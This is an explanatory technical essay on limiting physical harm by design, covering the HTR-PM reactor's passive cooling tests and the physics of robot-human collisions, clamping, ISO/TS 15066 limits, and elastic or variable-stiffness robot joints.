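The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in China's Shandong province, is a commercial power station with two reactors. Each reactor contains a bed of fuel balls about the size of billiard balls, cooled by helium. Each ball contains thousands of uranium particles with carbon and ceramic coatings that hold in radioactive material at temperatures up to about 1,620 °C.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested one reactor at a time, on 23 August and 1 September 2023, each running at 200 megawatts of heat. They switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blower and the pump that feeds water to the steam generator. Duckett, in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, reports that temperatures rose to around 900 °C, then fell and levelled off during 50 hours of monitoring. Heat escaped through the core and the vessel wall to an unpowered cooling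 system outside.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had demonstrated inherent safety on a commercial scale for the first time. Nuclear Engineering International went further, reporting that the reactors had moderated their own nuclear reactions. But *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by Germany's reactor safety institute GRS, says that the loss of power triggered a scram and the control rods went in. Feedback also helped to reduce the power, but these tests can't show that it would have been enough without the rods. The tests are good evidence about decay heat, which is the harder problem for a reactor of this size. They began at 80 percent power, based on GRS's figure of 250 megawatts for each reactor's full capacity.

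Evidence on feedback in this type of reactor comes from smaller ones. Japan's 30-megawatt HTTR has similar coated fuel in a different arrangement. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa et al., 2025) describes a test in which the coolant flow was stopped at full power while the control rods stayed in place. JAEA, the agency that runs the reactor, dates the test to 27 March 2024 and reports that the power fell to about zero and the reactor reached a stable state. The fuel stayed below its 1,600 °C limit.

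### Why the reactors are small

The HTR-PM can lose its decay heat through the vessel wall because its designers limited how much heat it makes and how far that heat has to travel. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives its power density as 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of that in an ordinary pressurised water reactor. Width matters even more. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly, the centre is hotter than the edge by

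ΔT = qR² / 4k

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, R is the radius and k is how well the material conducts heat. A real core is less regular than this, but the formula shows the difficulty. Doubling the power density doubles the temperature difference, while doubling the radius quadruples it. A designer who wants much more power from one core soon uses up the gap between 900 °C and 1,620 °C.

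Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, explains that designers commonly limit such reactors to about 200 megawatts for this reason, and suggests connecting many of them to build a large power station. This preserves each reactor's safety margin, but small reactors cost more for the power they produce. The HTR-PM's electricity costs about 20 percent more than that of commercial pressurised water reactors, though its designers expect mass production to close the gap.

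### Inherent and passive features

Nuclear engineers often use "inherent" and "passive" interchangeably. In the chemical engineers' sense, temperature feedback combined with a small reserve of reactivity is an inherent protection against a runaway chain reaction, because it limits how much energy a burst can release. Low power density and a narrow core are inherent protections against melting. The coatings on the fuel particles and the path that carries heat out through the vessel wall are passive, and they protect people only while they stay intact.

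GRS objects to calling the HTR-PM an inherently safe reactor and prefers "a reactor with inherently safe characteristics". Tests of the reactor involved a loss of cooling, but air or water can also enter the core. Either can corrode the graphite, and water also raises the reactivity. The steam generator sits lower than the reactor, which makes it harder for water to reach the core. If a steam pipe leaks, though, the plant may still have to close valves and release pressure in time.

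## How mass, speed and motor power bound the harm a robot can do

A robot arm that shares a workbench with people will sometimes hit them. Its designer can bound the harm by keeping the arm's mass, speed and motor strength low, much as the HTR-PM's designers did with the power and width of its core. Which of the three matters most depends on whether the person can move out of the way.

The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 ISO technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. It describes four ways of working. One, power and force limiting, lets a moving robot bump into someone as long as the force and pressure on the body stay under specified limits. Programmers need to know how fast the arm may move, so the specification uses a simple collision model to convert the force limits into speed limits.

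### Two masses and a spring

In the model, the robot is a mass M, the body part is a mass m, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. Both masses are effective masses. The robot's effective mass is its resistance to acceleration at the point and in the direction of contact. This differs from its total mass because an arm turns about its joints and some parts move more than others. Similarly, a man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but its effective mass in the specification is 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

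Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is still. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up, squeezing the spring between them, until both are moving at the same speed u. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and pushes hardest. The collision doesn't change the total momentum, so

Mv = (M + m)u

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it. The difference is in the spring:

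E = ½Mv² − ½(M + m)u² = ½μv², where μ = Mm / (M + m)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F holds energy F²/2k. If F is the most force that the body part should bear, the highest permitted speed follows:

½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F / √(μk)

In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) review the specification and set out this derivation. They point out that whether the robot and the hand bounce apart afterwards or stay together makes no difference, because the force has already peaked. The specification assumes that they don't bounce, which is unrealistic but leads to the same formula.

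### A robot strikes a hand

For hands and fingers, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The force limit is 140 newtons for lasting contact, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 280 newtons for a brief blow.

The robot in this example is the Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm common in research laboratories. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. Zanella and colleagues put this at 5.545 kilograms for a Panda with nothing in its grip. The reduced mass and the permitted speed are then

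μ = (5.545 × 0.6) / 6.145 = 0.541 kg

v = 280 / √(0.541 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s

At this speed, an ordinary walking pace, the arm carries 5.4 joules, but only 0.52 joules go into squeezing the hand. Most of the rest stays in the arm as motion, and the arm can still push the person into something else.

The same calculation for the face gives only 0.15 metres per second. The face has a limit of 65 newtons, and the specification doesn't double it for brief contact.

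### Where the limits come from

The reliability of these speeds depends on the limits they are based on, which come from two separate sources. The specification's pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study commissioned by DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Researchers pressed a small metal tool against 100 adults at 29 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf, and recorded the point at which pressure became painful. The resulting limits range from 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple to 300 on the pad of the forefinger.

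DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of them were at or below the limit. A robot pressing exactly at the limit would therefore hurt most people slightly. The force limits, which the speed formula uses, came from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The doubling for brief contact also came from earlier literature. DGUV considers all these values cautious enough, but in 2017 it was preparing further research on force and brief contact.

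The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and calculated new limits for brief and lasting contact at all 29 places on the body. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have the results and will take them into account in their next revision.

### When a lighter robot helps

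Rearranging the formula gives the peak force of a collision as v√(μk). Halving the speed halves the force, whatever the two masses are. The robot's mass affects the force only through μ, and its effect depends on what the robot hits. The table gives the permitted speeds for a brief blow to the hand and to the chest. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre.

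| Robot's effective mass | Hand (0.6 kg) | Chest (40 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1.32 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| 20 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 5.5 kg (Panda) | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 2 kg | 1.50 m/s | 1.28 m/s |
| 0.6 kg | 1.87 m/s | 2.30 m/s |
| 0.2 kg | 2.64 m/s | 3.97 m/s |

Cutting the robot's mass from 100 kilograms to 5.5 raises the permitted speed for contact with a hand by only 5 percent. A heavy robot hardly slows down when it hits a hand, so the force is what it takes to accelerate the hand's 0.6 kilograms to the robot's speed, and extra robot mass adds almost nothing to it. The impact slows the robot substantially only when the robot is about as light as the hand. A chest is much heavier, so the same cut in mass more than doubles the permitted speed.

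Crash tests confirm that mass plays a limited role. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes driving a 14-kilogram arm into a car-crash dummy at up to 2 metres per second, followed by tests with industrial robots of various weights. The paper concludes that, by the car industry's head-injury measures, a robot of any mass poses no threat to a head that is free to move at speeds up to about 2 metres per second. This limit is much higher than the 0.15 metres per second calculated for the face, mainly because the car industry designed its measures to separate life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, which makes them of little use for predicting a bruise.

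Some earlier work had made mass look far more dangerous. In *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator*, Zinn, Khatib and colleagues calculated that the PUMA 560 industrial arm, moving at 1 metre per second, would score over 500 on the Head Injury Criterion, enough to cause injury. Haddadin and colleagues found that a 2004 paper by the same Stanford group had entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of the multiples of gravity used in the criterion. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so this error inflates scores about 300-fold. The PUMA figure probably contains the same error.

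### Gears and reflected inertia

Zinn and colleagues were on firmer ground about what makes an arm's effective mass so large. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force), so nearly every robot has gears between the motor and the joint. If the gear ratio is n, the motor's rotor turns n times for each turn of the joint. With the joint turning at speed ω, a rotor of inertia J has kinetic energy

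½J(nω)² = ½(n²J)ω²

Anyone pushing on the arm therefore feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by n². This is its reflected inertia.

The BioRob, a light research arm from the Technical University of Darmstadt, provides some real numbers. Lens, von Stryk and Karguth (2012), in *Safety Properties and Collision Behavior of Robotic Arms with Elastic Tendon Actuation*, give the rotor in its second joint an inertia of 0.00000333 kg m² and a gear ratio of 80:

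n²J = 6,400 × 0.00000333 = 0.0213 kg m²

Dividing the rotor's reflected inertia by r² gives its effective mass at a distance r from the joint. At 30 centimetres, this is 0.24 kilograms. Doubling the gear ratio to 160 would raise it to 0.95 kilograms with the same rotor.

A gear ratio of n multiplies the motor's torque by n but its effective inertia by n², so a small motor geared up for strength can make a light arm hit hard. According to Zinn and colleagues, the gears in most robots more than double the arm's effective inertia. The PUMA 560 can lift about 2.2 kilograms, but in one pose its effective mass is nearly 25 kilograms. In the same pose, a human arm has an effective mass of 2.1 kilograms and the BioRob 0.34.

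### Clamping

The speed formula leaves out the motor's strength, because a free impact is over too quickly for it to matter. When the Panda hits a hand, the force peaks after

t = (π/2)√(μ/k) ≈ 0.004 seconds

If the motors push forward with a steady 50 newtons throughout, the peak force in the model is about 285 newtons instead of 280. Nearly all of the push goes into accelerating the arm.

This changes if the hand is lying on a table and the robot traps it, which engineers call clamping. Because the hand can't move away, it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's whole effective mass. All of the arm's kinetic energy can now go into the hand. Under the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, the Panda's permitted speed falls from 1.39 to 0.22 metres per second. The robot's mass also matters much more, since a 100-kilogram robot could move at only 0.05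 metres per second and a 0.2-kilogram one at 1.14.

After the arm has stopped, the motor goes on pushing. The force on the hand is

F = τ / d

where τ is the motor's torque at the joint and d is the distance from the joint to the line along which the arm pushes. A joint with 10 newton-metres of torque, half a metre from that line, presses with 20 newtons, which a person can easily push away. With 100 newton-metres it presses with 200, which is over the limit for a hand and lasts until something switches the motor off.

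A weak motor doesn't fully protect people, because the force it can produce depends on the arm's pose. As an arm straightens, its elbow moves closer to the line between the shoulder and the hand. If the gap shrinks to 2 centimetres, 10 newton-metres of torque at the elbow produces 500 newtons of force. Haddadin and colleagues found that even light robots can become seriously dangerous in nearly straight poses. A mechanical stop that kept the elbow bent would limit the force but would reduce the arm's reach.

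Clamping deserves more attention than free impacts. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American union United Auto Workers in which most robot injuries involved clamping. In an earlier paper, *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues presumed that clamping was largely responsible for deaths caused by industrial robots. DGUV reports that the risk of clamping hands and forearms usually determines how engineers have to design a shared workplace.

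A robot's usual safe state can make clamping worse. Many robots lock their joint brakes after a collision to stop the arm from sagging, and a trapped person then can't push the arm away. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

Zanella and colleagues' most serious criticism of ISO/TS 15066 concerns clamping. The specification lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but keeps the formula for a hand that can move away. This would let the Panda travel at 0.69 metres per second, three times the speed that the model allows for a trapped hand. At that speed, the model gives a peak force of about 450 newtons, well over even the 280 newtons allowed for a moment. DGUV's guidance partly remedies this by telling companies that install robots to measure real contact forces with an instrument fixed in place. The fixed instrument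 is a good stand-in for a trapped hand, so the measurement should expose a speed that the formula wrongly permits.

### The BioRob with no collision detection

*Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction* (Lens and von Stryk, 2012) examined how hard the BioRob arm could hit and squeeze someone if nothing detected the collision. The arm weighs 4 kilograms and can carry 2. Its motors sit near the base and pull the joints through cables, so the outer part of the arm is very light. Springs in the cables keep the motors' reflected inertia from contributing to the first moments of an impact.

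They placed a force-measuring plate in the arm's path and gave the arm a target beneath it, so that it would hit the plate and keep pushing. It struck at 1.23 metres per second with an effective mass of 0.365 kilograms and 0.28 joules of kinetic energy. With a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the calculated peak force was

F = √(2kE) = √(2 × 50,000 × 0.28) ≈ 168 N

The plate recorded a peak force of 178.5 newtons, which lasted about 7 milliseconds. The arm then pressed steadily with about 17 newtons. At full torque, it could have pressed with 24.7 newtons in that pose, about the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag.

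Both figures are within the limits for a hand, but the blow would be far too hard for a face. This arm's speed limit from the formula is only about 0.4 metres per second against a face, which is less than three times the Panda's speed even though the arm has one-fifteenth of the Panda's effective mass.

Lens and colleagues also simulated a worse failure, in which a fault holds every motor at full voltage. The arm reached 6.33 metres per second before hitting an object about as soft as a neck. The impact force peaked at 179 newtons, and the clamping force afterwards was 79 newtons. When they simulated the same arm with its motors mounted rigidly in the joints, the clamping force rose only slightly, to 90 newtons, because the motors were just as strong, but the peak impact force rose to 822 newtons.

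The figure of 179 newtons may be too low. Lens and colleagues assumed a neck stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, while ISO/TS 15066 uses 50,000. Force grows with the square root of stiffness, so the specification's value would give roughly 400 newtons, above its limit of 300 for a brief blow to the neck. Low mass can't entirely make up for a speed of six metres per second, which is very fast for a robot arm.

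They also tested fuses. In the simulation, the fuse in the second joint blew 23 milliseconds after contact, too late to reduce the impact but soon enough to end the clamping. A fuse is simpler than a sensor and a controller, but it is still a guard, and it can only help if the danger lasts longer than the fuse takes to blow.

The drawback of the springs was that they stored 2.06 joules while the arm pressed on the plate, about seven times the kinetic energy of the original blow. If the arm suddenly slipped free, that energy could in the worst case produce an impact of 453 newtons. Lens and von Stryk concluded that the arm does need collision detection, so that the motors can let the springs unwind. The arm's light construction still made detection much easier, because the detector only has to act before a trapped person pulls free, rather than within the few milliseconds available to prevent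 an injury from a heavy, fast arm.

### A robot vacuum cleaner

The most familiar robots near people have very little energy to begin with. More than 50 million Roombas have worked in private homes, according to Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. Taking round figures of 3.5 kilograms and 0.3 metres per second for a robot vacuum cleaner, its kinetic energy is

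E = ½ × 3.5 × 0.3² ≈ 0.16 J

A one-kilogram bag of sugar gains as much by falling 1.6 centimetres.

If the machine runs into the shin of someone standing up, ISO/TS 15066 treats the leg as having the person's full weight behind it, 75 kilograms, and gives it a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre. The reduced mass is 3.34 kilograms and the peak force is

F = 0.3 × √(3.34 × 60,000) ≈ 134 N

The limit for a brief blow to the lower leg is 260 newtons. Even with a rigid front and no sensor, the vacuum cleaner hits with about half that force. After the impact, it can't push harder than its wheels can grip, which on most floors is less than its weight of 34 newtons.

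A 3.5-kilogram floor-cleaning robot has so little energy when driving on a level floor that its bump sensor can be crude. A switch behind a loose bumper, which closes only after the robot has hit something, is good enough. If the switch sticks, the robot nudges someone's leg and spins its wheels, and the main loss is that the floor doesn't get cleaned. The sensors that detect the top of a staircase matter more, because a robot that drops one metre gains 34 joules, over 200 times its energy on the flat, and somebody might be standing below.

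### Collaborative applications

A factory robot has to do heavier or faster work, and keeping it within the limits can make it very slow. Without sensors to tell which part of the body it might hit, a robot has to move as though every collision will be with a face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that this limits the Panda to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. If the robot could reliably recognise that it was approaching an arm or a torso with room to move, it could travel more than ten times as fast. They recommend developing systems that can do this, but people's safety would then depend on cameras and software identifying the right body part in time.

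They criticise other simplifications in the specification. Estimating a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts usually gives too high a figure, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some poses the figure is too low, which is dangerous. The force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre. A larger, rounder surface spreads the load and could justify a higher speed, while a sharp tool calls for a lower one. The specification also gives little guidance on prolonged contact, such as a person and a robot carrying something together, where the harm may come from strain rather than impact.

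The effect of the tool is a good reason to be wary of the term "collaborative robot", or cobot, which manufacturers use for light arms with rounded edges. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe cobots are inherently safe may not protect workers adequately.

In February 2025, the second part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, dropped the term "collaborative robot", Packaging News reported. Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can now count as collaborative. The new edition also includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that the methods for brief and lasting contact did not change, so the problem with clamped hands remains.

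### Software caps and weak motors

A controller can hold a strong motor to a low torque. While the controller works, a clamped hand feels the same force as it would from a weak motor. But the strong motor can press harder if a sensor fails, the software has a fault, or somebody changes the setting. DGUV notes that people can normally adjust a robot's safety limits, and must do so when they install or reprogram it. It therefore expects such robots to have a lockable mode switch and an enabling switch, which a person must hold for the robot to move during setup. It makes an exception for miniature robots, whose safety comes from their design.

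The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes the same distinction in its new classes of robot. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms
- its tip can't exceed 250 millimetres per second
- it can't press with more than 50 newtons.

A robot's class depends on the most its hardware can do, ignoring any limit set by its safety functions. A powerful arm whose software caps its force at 50 newtons is still Class II.

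The class determines how reliable the robot's safety functions have to be, with lower requirements for robots that can do less harm. Standards grade these functions by performance level, from a to e. Class II robots need level d, which generally means either two channels, so that one fault doesn't disable the protection, or fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours. Class I robots need only level b, which a single unmonitored channel can achieve.

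A collision with a Class I robot can still hurt, because the 50 newtons is a clamping force and doesn't limit the initial blow. A robot with 10 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of about 5 kilograms under the ISO/TS 15066 rule. At 250 millimetres per second, the contact model gives a blow to the face of about 105 newtons, well over the limit of 65. The company installing the robot therefore still has to keep it away from people's faces or slow it down. Ferraro and colleagues add that some applications will need safety functions better than level b, depending on the tool.

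Software can also make an arm yield to outside forces as though it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) propose a controller that does this in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. They put the lower mass into the speed formula, which then permits faster motion. In simulations of two arms, including the Panda, the robots moved faster within the calculated limits.

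Zinn and colleagues had already pointed out that torque control can soften a slow push, but that in a fast impact the arm hits with its real inertia before the controller can respond. The force on a hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact. An abdomen is much softer, so by the same formula a blow from the Panda would take about 35 milliseconds to peak, which gives the controller a better chance of responding in time. Until physical tests show that such a controller reduces the first peak, a designer should use the arm's real mass for hands and heads.

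A software cap has a clear advantage over a weak motor because it lets the same arm press gently while a person works beside it and lift a gearbox when nobody is near. A factory that needs to do both jobs will probably buy the strong arm, and its workers will depend on the cap being set correctly each time they approach the arm.

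## Springs in robot joints

A controller can't soften the first few milliseconds of a collision, because the force peaks before the motor can respond. A spring between the motor and the arm acts from the moment of contact, with no sensor or program. The arm can stop suddenly while the motor keeps turning and winds up the spring, so at first the person feels only the arm's inertia. In the early 2000s, several research groups built robots around this idea and expected them to be much safer. Later tests and simulations showed that the benefit depends on how light the arm is, and that a spring can make an arm move faster than the motor alone could.

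### Series elastic actuators

In an ordinary robot joint, a motor turns a gearbox and the gearbox turns the link, the rigid piece of arm that the joint moves. Designers usually make this connection as stiff as they can so that the link closely follows the motor's motion. A series elastic actuator has a spring between the gearbox and the link. Electronics360's *Series elastic actuators explained* (2026) traces the idea to Pratt and Williamson, who introduced it at MIT in 1995.

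The spring also serves as a force sensor. The torque passing through it is

τ = kφ

where k is the spring's stiffness and φ is the angle through which it has twisted. One of the first MIT actuators had a steel spring with a stiffness of 34 newton-metres per radian, so a torque of 1.5 newton-metres twisted it by 0.044 radians, or 2.5 degrees. The controller measures the twist and turns the motor until the torque is right. It could instead estimate the torque from the motor's current, but friction in the gears makes that less accurate. The spring sits on the far side of the gears, so its twist depends only on the torque that reaches the link.

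### The first milliseconds of a collision

When an elastic arm hits somebody, the link slows down first. The motor is still turning at its old speed, so it twists the spring further. The spring then pushes harder on the link and slows the motor. If the spring is soft enough, the first impact ends before this push has grown much. The person feels the effect of the motor's reflected inertia, which can be larger than the link's, later as a second push.

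Haddadin, Laue and colleagues (2009), in *Kick it with Elasticity*, simulated both pushes to study whether robots could safely play football against people. They modelled a kick to the abdomen at 7.5 metres per second, far faster than robots normally move near people. The kicking leg was a hypothetical faster version of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) lightweight arm, which they had also driven into a crash-test dummy. At the foot, the link had an effective mass of 4 kilograms and the motor added another 13. The person's torso had a mass of 34 kilograms and a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre.

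The formula for two masses and a spring gives the peak force with the motor rigidly attached, and then with the link alone:

μ = (17 × 34) / 51 = 11.33 kg, so F = 7.5 × √(11.33 × 20,000) ≈ 3,570 N

μ = (4 × 34) / 38 = 3.58 kg, so F = 7.5 × √(3.58 × 20,000) ≈ 2,010 N

The European car-testing programme sets a limit of 2,500 newtons for the abdomen. In the simulations, a very stiff robot clearly exceeded this limit, while the first force peak from the more flexible DLR arm stayed below it. The motor's push caused a second peak about 50 milliseconds later, which was larger than the first if the robot did not react. Braking the motor as soon as the robot detected the collision reduced the second peak to about the size of the first.

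The spring alone reduced the first blow, but protection from the second depended on a detector and a brake. The researchers also tried adding damping, which resists faster motion more strongly. With damping and much softer joints, the danger to the abdomen disappeared even without collision detection.

Springs in the joints help only if the joints can bend. When a robot's leg is straight and the blow comes along its length, the joints can't give way, and the person feels far more of the robot's mass.

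### Bandwidth and oscillation

A soft spring makes a robot harder to control. To change the force on the link, the motor has to wind or unwind the spring, and to do this quickly it has to keep reversing its own inertia. The difficulty depends on the natural frequency of the motor and spring:

f = (1/2π)√(k/J)

where J is the motor's reflected inertia. In the early MIT actuator J was 0.02 kg m², which gives a natural frequency of about 6.6 hertz. If something holds the link still and the controller asks for a torque that alternates at three times this frequency, the motor has to produce eight times the torque that reaches the link. A rigid joint needs nothing extra. Engineers call the range of frequencies that a joint can follow its bandwidth, and a softer spring usually reduces it.

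The link also bounces on the spring after a sudden start or stop. Using a stronger controller to stop the bouncing can fail, for reasons Mehta and Losey explain in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*. A controller that measures the link's position and corrects it through the motor behaves like another spring, with a stiffness c. In the simplest arrangement, they can guarantee that the joint will stay stable in a person's hands only if c is no greater than k, the stiffness of the physical spring. If c is larger, the joint may feed energy into the contact and start to shake. A robot with soft springs must therefore correct its errors gently, so it follows its path less accurately.

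They propose controlling the motor's position instead of the link's. Someone who pushes slowly on the link then feels the spring and the controller in series, with a combined stiffness of

kc / (k + c)

The stiffness a person feels when pushing on the robot is always less than the spring's own stiffness, k. With a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre and a controller ten times as stiff, the person feels 909 newtons per metre. The controller can therefore be made much stiffer without making the robot feel hard. Because the link can still bounce, Mehta and Losey add a damper beside the spring. In hardware experiments, their robot tracked its path accurately and still felt soft. However, a damper resists fast motion most, so it reduces some of the spring's advantage in a sudden collision.

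### The Stanford two-motor design

Zinn and colleagues at Stanford tried to recover the lost performance by giving each joint two motors. Most of the torque an arm needs changes slowly, because much of it holds up the arm and its load. In their design, a large motor in the base supplies this slowly changing torque through a spring and cables. A small motor at the joint makes quick corrections through a stiff connection with little gearing, so it adds little inertia.

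Zinn and colleagues built a two-joint prototype and reduced its effective joint inertia almost tenfold. With the base motors alone, the arm could follow position commands up to about 2 hertz. Adding the small motors raised this to 5 hertz and cut the shoulder's tracking error from about 0.04 radians to 0.004. Vibration in the test stand was the main limit on performance, so a better-mounted arm would probably have done better.

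The group had badly overestimated the head injuries that conventional arms would cause, but that mistake doesn't affect these measurements. The design's complexity is a more serious drawback, since each joint needs an extra motor and an elastic cable drive. Zinn and colleagues suggested using the design only where it mattered most. A compact wrist, for example, could keep ordinary small motors, because the low inertia of the inner joints would still limit the blow.

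### Variable stiffness actuators

Antonio Bicchi and Giovanni Tonietti at the University of Pisa made the spring adjustable. A robot needs precision mainly when it starts, stops or handles something, and it does these things slowly. It can do the most damage in the middle of a movement, when it is moving fast and small errors matter less. In *VSA-II*, Schiavi, Grioli and colleagues call the resulting rule "Stiff-&-Slow and Soft-&-Fast".

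In *Safe and Fast Actuators for Machines Interacting with Humans*, Bicchi, Tonietti and Schiavi describe a prototype in which two motors turn the joint through a belt, and three spring-loaded pulleys keep the belt tight. The controller sets both the joint's position and its stiffness by choosing the angles of the two motors. People similarly stiffen an elbow by tensing the muscles on both sides of it.

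Schiavi and colleagues tested a later version by swinging a 135-gram aluminium bar into a hinged weight at constant speed, with the joint at several stiffness settings. The weight's acceleration had two peaks, the first from the bar and the second from the motors and gears. Softer settings delayed the second peak and made the impact less severe.

Changing a joint's stiffness takes time because a mechanism inside the joint has to move. Grioli, Wolf and colleagues recommend in *Variable Stiffness Actuators* that manufacturers state how long the change takes. The force on a struck hand can peak in 4 milliseconds, so the joint has to be soft before the collision. If a fault leaves it stiff while the arm is moving fast, the person feels much more of the motor's inertia. A fixed soft spring performs less well, but it protects people more dependably because no controller can set its stiffness wrongly.

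### The Head Injury Criterion

Most of this early work judged safety by the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses to assess blows to the head. It combines the strength of the head's acceleration with its duration:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā²·⁵

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end times of an interval, in seconds, and ā is the head's average acceleration over that interval, in multiples of gravity. The analyst tries every interval up to a maximum length and keeps the highest score. An acceleration of 20 times gravity for 10 milliseconds scores 0.01 × 20²·⁵, or about 18. Doubling the acceleration raises the score to about 101. American car-safety rules allow a score of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man, with intervals of up to 15 milliseconds.

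Bicchi and colleagues made the same unit error as the Stanford group, which inflates scores about 300-fold. They planned the prototype's movements around a maximum score of 75, which is 0.25 on the car industry's scale. The American limit is nearly three thousand times higher. Their finding that a softer joint scores lower still holds, but the danger they were reducing was tiny by this measure.

Schiavi and colleagues used the right units and obtained scores of roughly 0.012 to 0.024. They warned that the scores don't correspond to any level of human injury, because their impact tests used a scaled-down weight in place of a head.

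Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) pointed out that no service robot of the time reached the criterion's danger thresholds. The force needed to break a bone is a more useful measure for lesser injuries.

### The 2010 elasticity result

*New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2010) challenged the claim that springs make robots safer. It found that in full-size robots, elastic joints reduced neither the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) nor the impact force compared with conventional joints that already flex considerably.

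Many lightweight arms flex in this way without any deliberate spring. The DLR arm's harmonic drives are compact gears that work by bending a thin toothed ring, and its torque sensors twist slightly under load. In the group's earlier crash tests, the peak force on the dummy's head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that the arm's ordinary flexibility was enough to decouple the motor from the link for that long.

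A rough calculation shows how little a softer spring could add. Suppose that the DLR arm hits someone's upper jaw at 2 metres per second. The football study gives the head a mass of 4 kilograms and the jaw a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. It puts the arm's own flexibility at 13,000 newtons per metre at the point of contact. If the person feels only the link's 4 kilograms, the reduced mass is 2 kilograms and the peak force is

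F = 2 × √(2 × 100,000) ≈ 890 N

This peak comes after 7 milliseconds. By then the motor has travelled only about 2.5 millimetres further than the link, so the joint is pushing with

13,000 × 0.0025 ≈ 33 N

A joint ten times softer would push with about 3 newtons instead of 33, but the total impact force would still be close to 890 newtons, because nearly all of it comes from stopping the link, and a joint spring can't change the link's mass.

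The next table repeats the calculation for lighter links, with a motor that adds 13 kilograms of effective mass when rigidly attached.

| Effective mass of the link | Peak force, motor rigidly attached | Peak force, motor isolated by a spring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 1,140 N | 890 N |
| 1 kg | 1,120 N | 570 N |
| 0.4 kg | 1,110 N | 380 N |

Isolating the motor reduces the force by about a fifth when the link is heavy and by two-thirds when it is very light. This largely reconciles the 2010 result with the more hopeful ones. The Pisa group tested a small aluminium bar. The BioRob has very light links, and springs cut its simulated impact force from 822 newtons to 179. Lens and von Stryk report that in three of its four joints the motor's reflected inertia is greater than the link's. A full-size arm with motors in its joints has much heavier links, and it usually already flexes enough to isolate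 the motors from a hard, brief blow.

The jaw example also shows the weakness of the HIC, which can be far below the American limit of 700 even when a blow is strong enough to break a jaw. In the same model, the 4-kilogram link's HIC is about 34 with the motor rigidly attached and about 14 with a spring isolating it. The spring more than halves the HIC, but both blows exceed 660 newtons, the force that breaks an upper jaw according to the football study.

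A spring in the joint can do more to reduce the impact force when the robot hits a softer part of the body, because the contact lasts longer and the motor has more time to add to the force. Haddadin, Krieger and colleagues (2012), in *On impact decoupling properties of elastic robots and time optimal velocity maximization*, worked out how the peak force depends on the joint's stiffness, the link's inertia, and the stiffness and inertia of whatever the robot hits. A designer therefore can't judge a spring without knowing what it connects and what the arm might hit.

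### Links that move faster than their motors

The 2010 paper also identified conditions in which an elastic joint could be more dangerous than a rigid one. One concern is that a spring can store energy and then release it into the link.

Suppose a motor suddenly starts turning at a steady speed u and pulls a link along through a spring. The link lags behind at first, which winds up the spring. The spring then pulls the link forward until it overtakes the motor. Relative to the motor, the link first moves backwards at u and half a cycle later moves forwards at u, so its speed relative to the room is then 2u. In the football study, Haddadin and colleagues showed that reversing the motor at the right moment can raise this to 4u after a full cycle, if the motor is strong enough and there is no friction.

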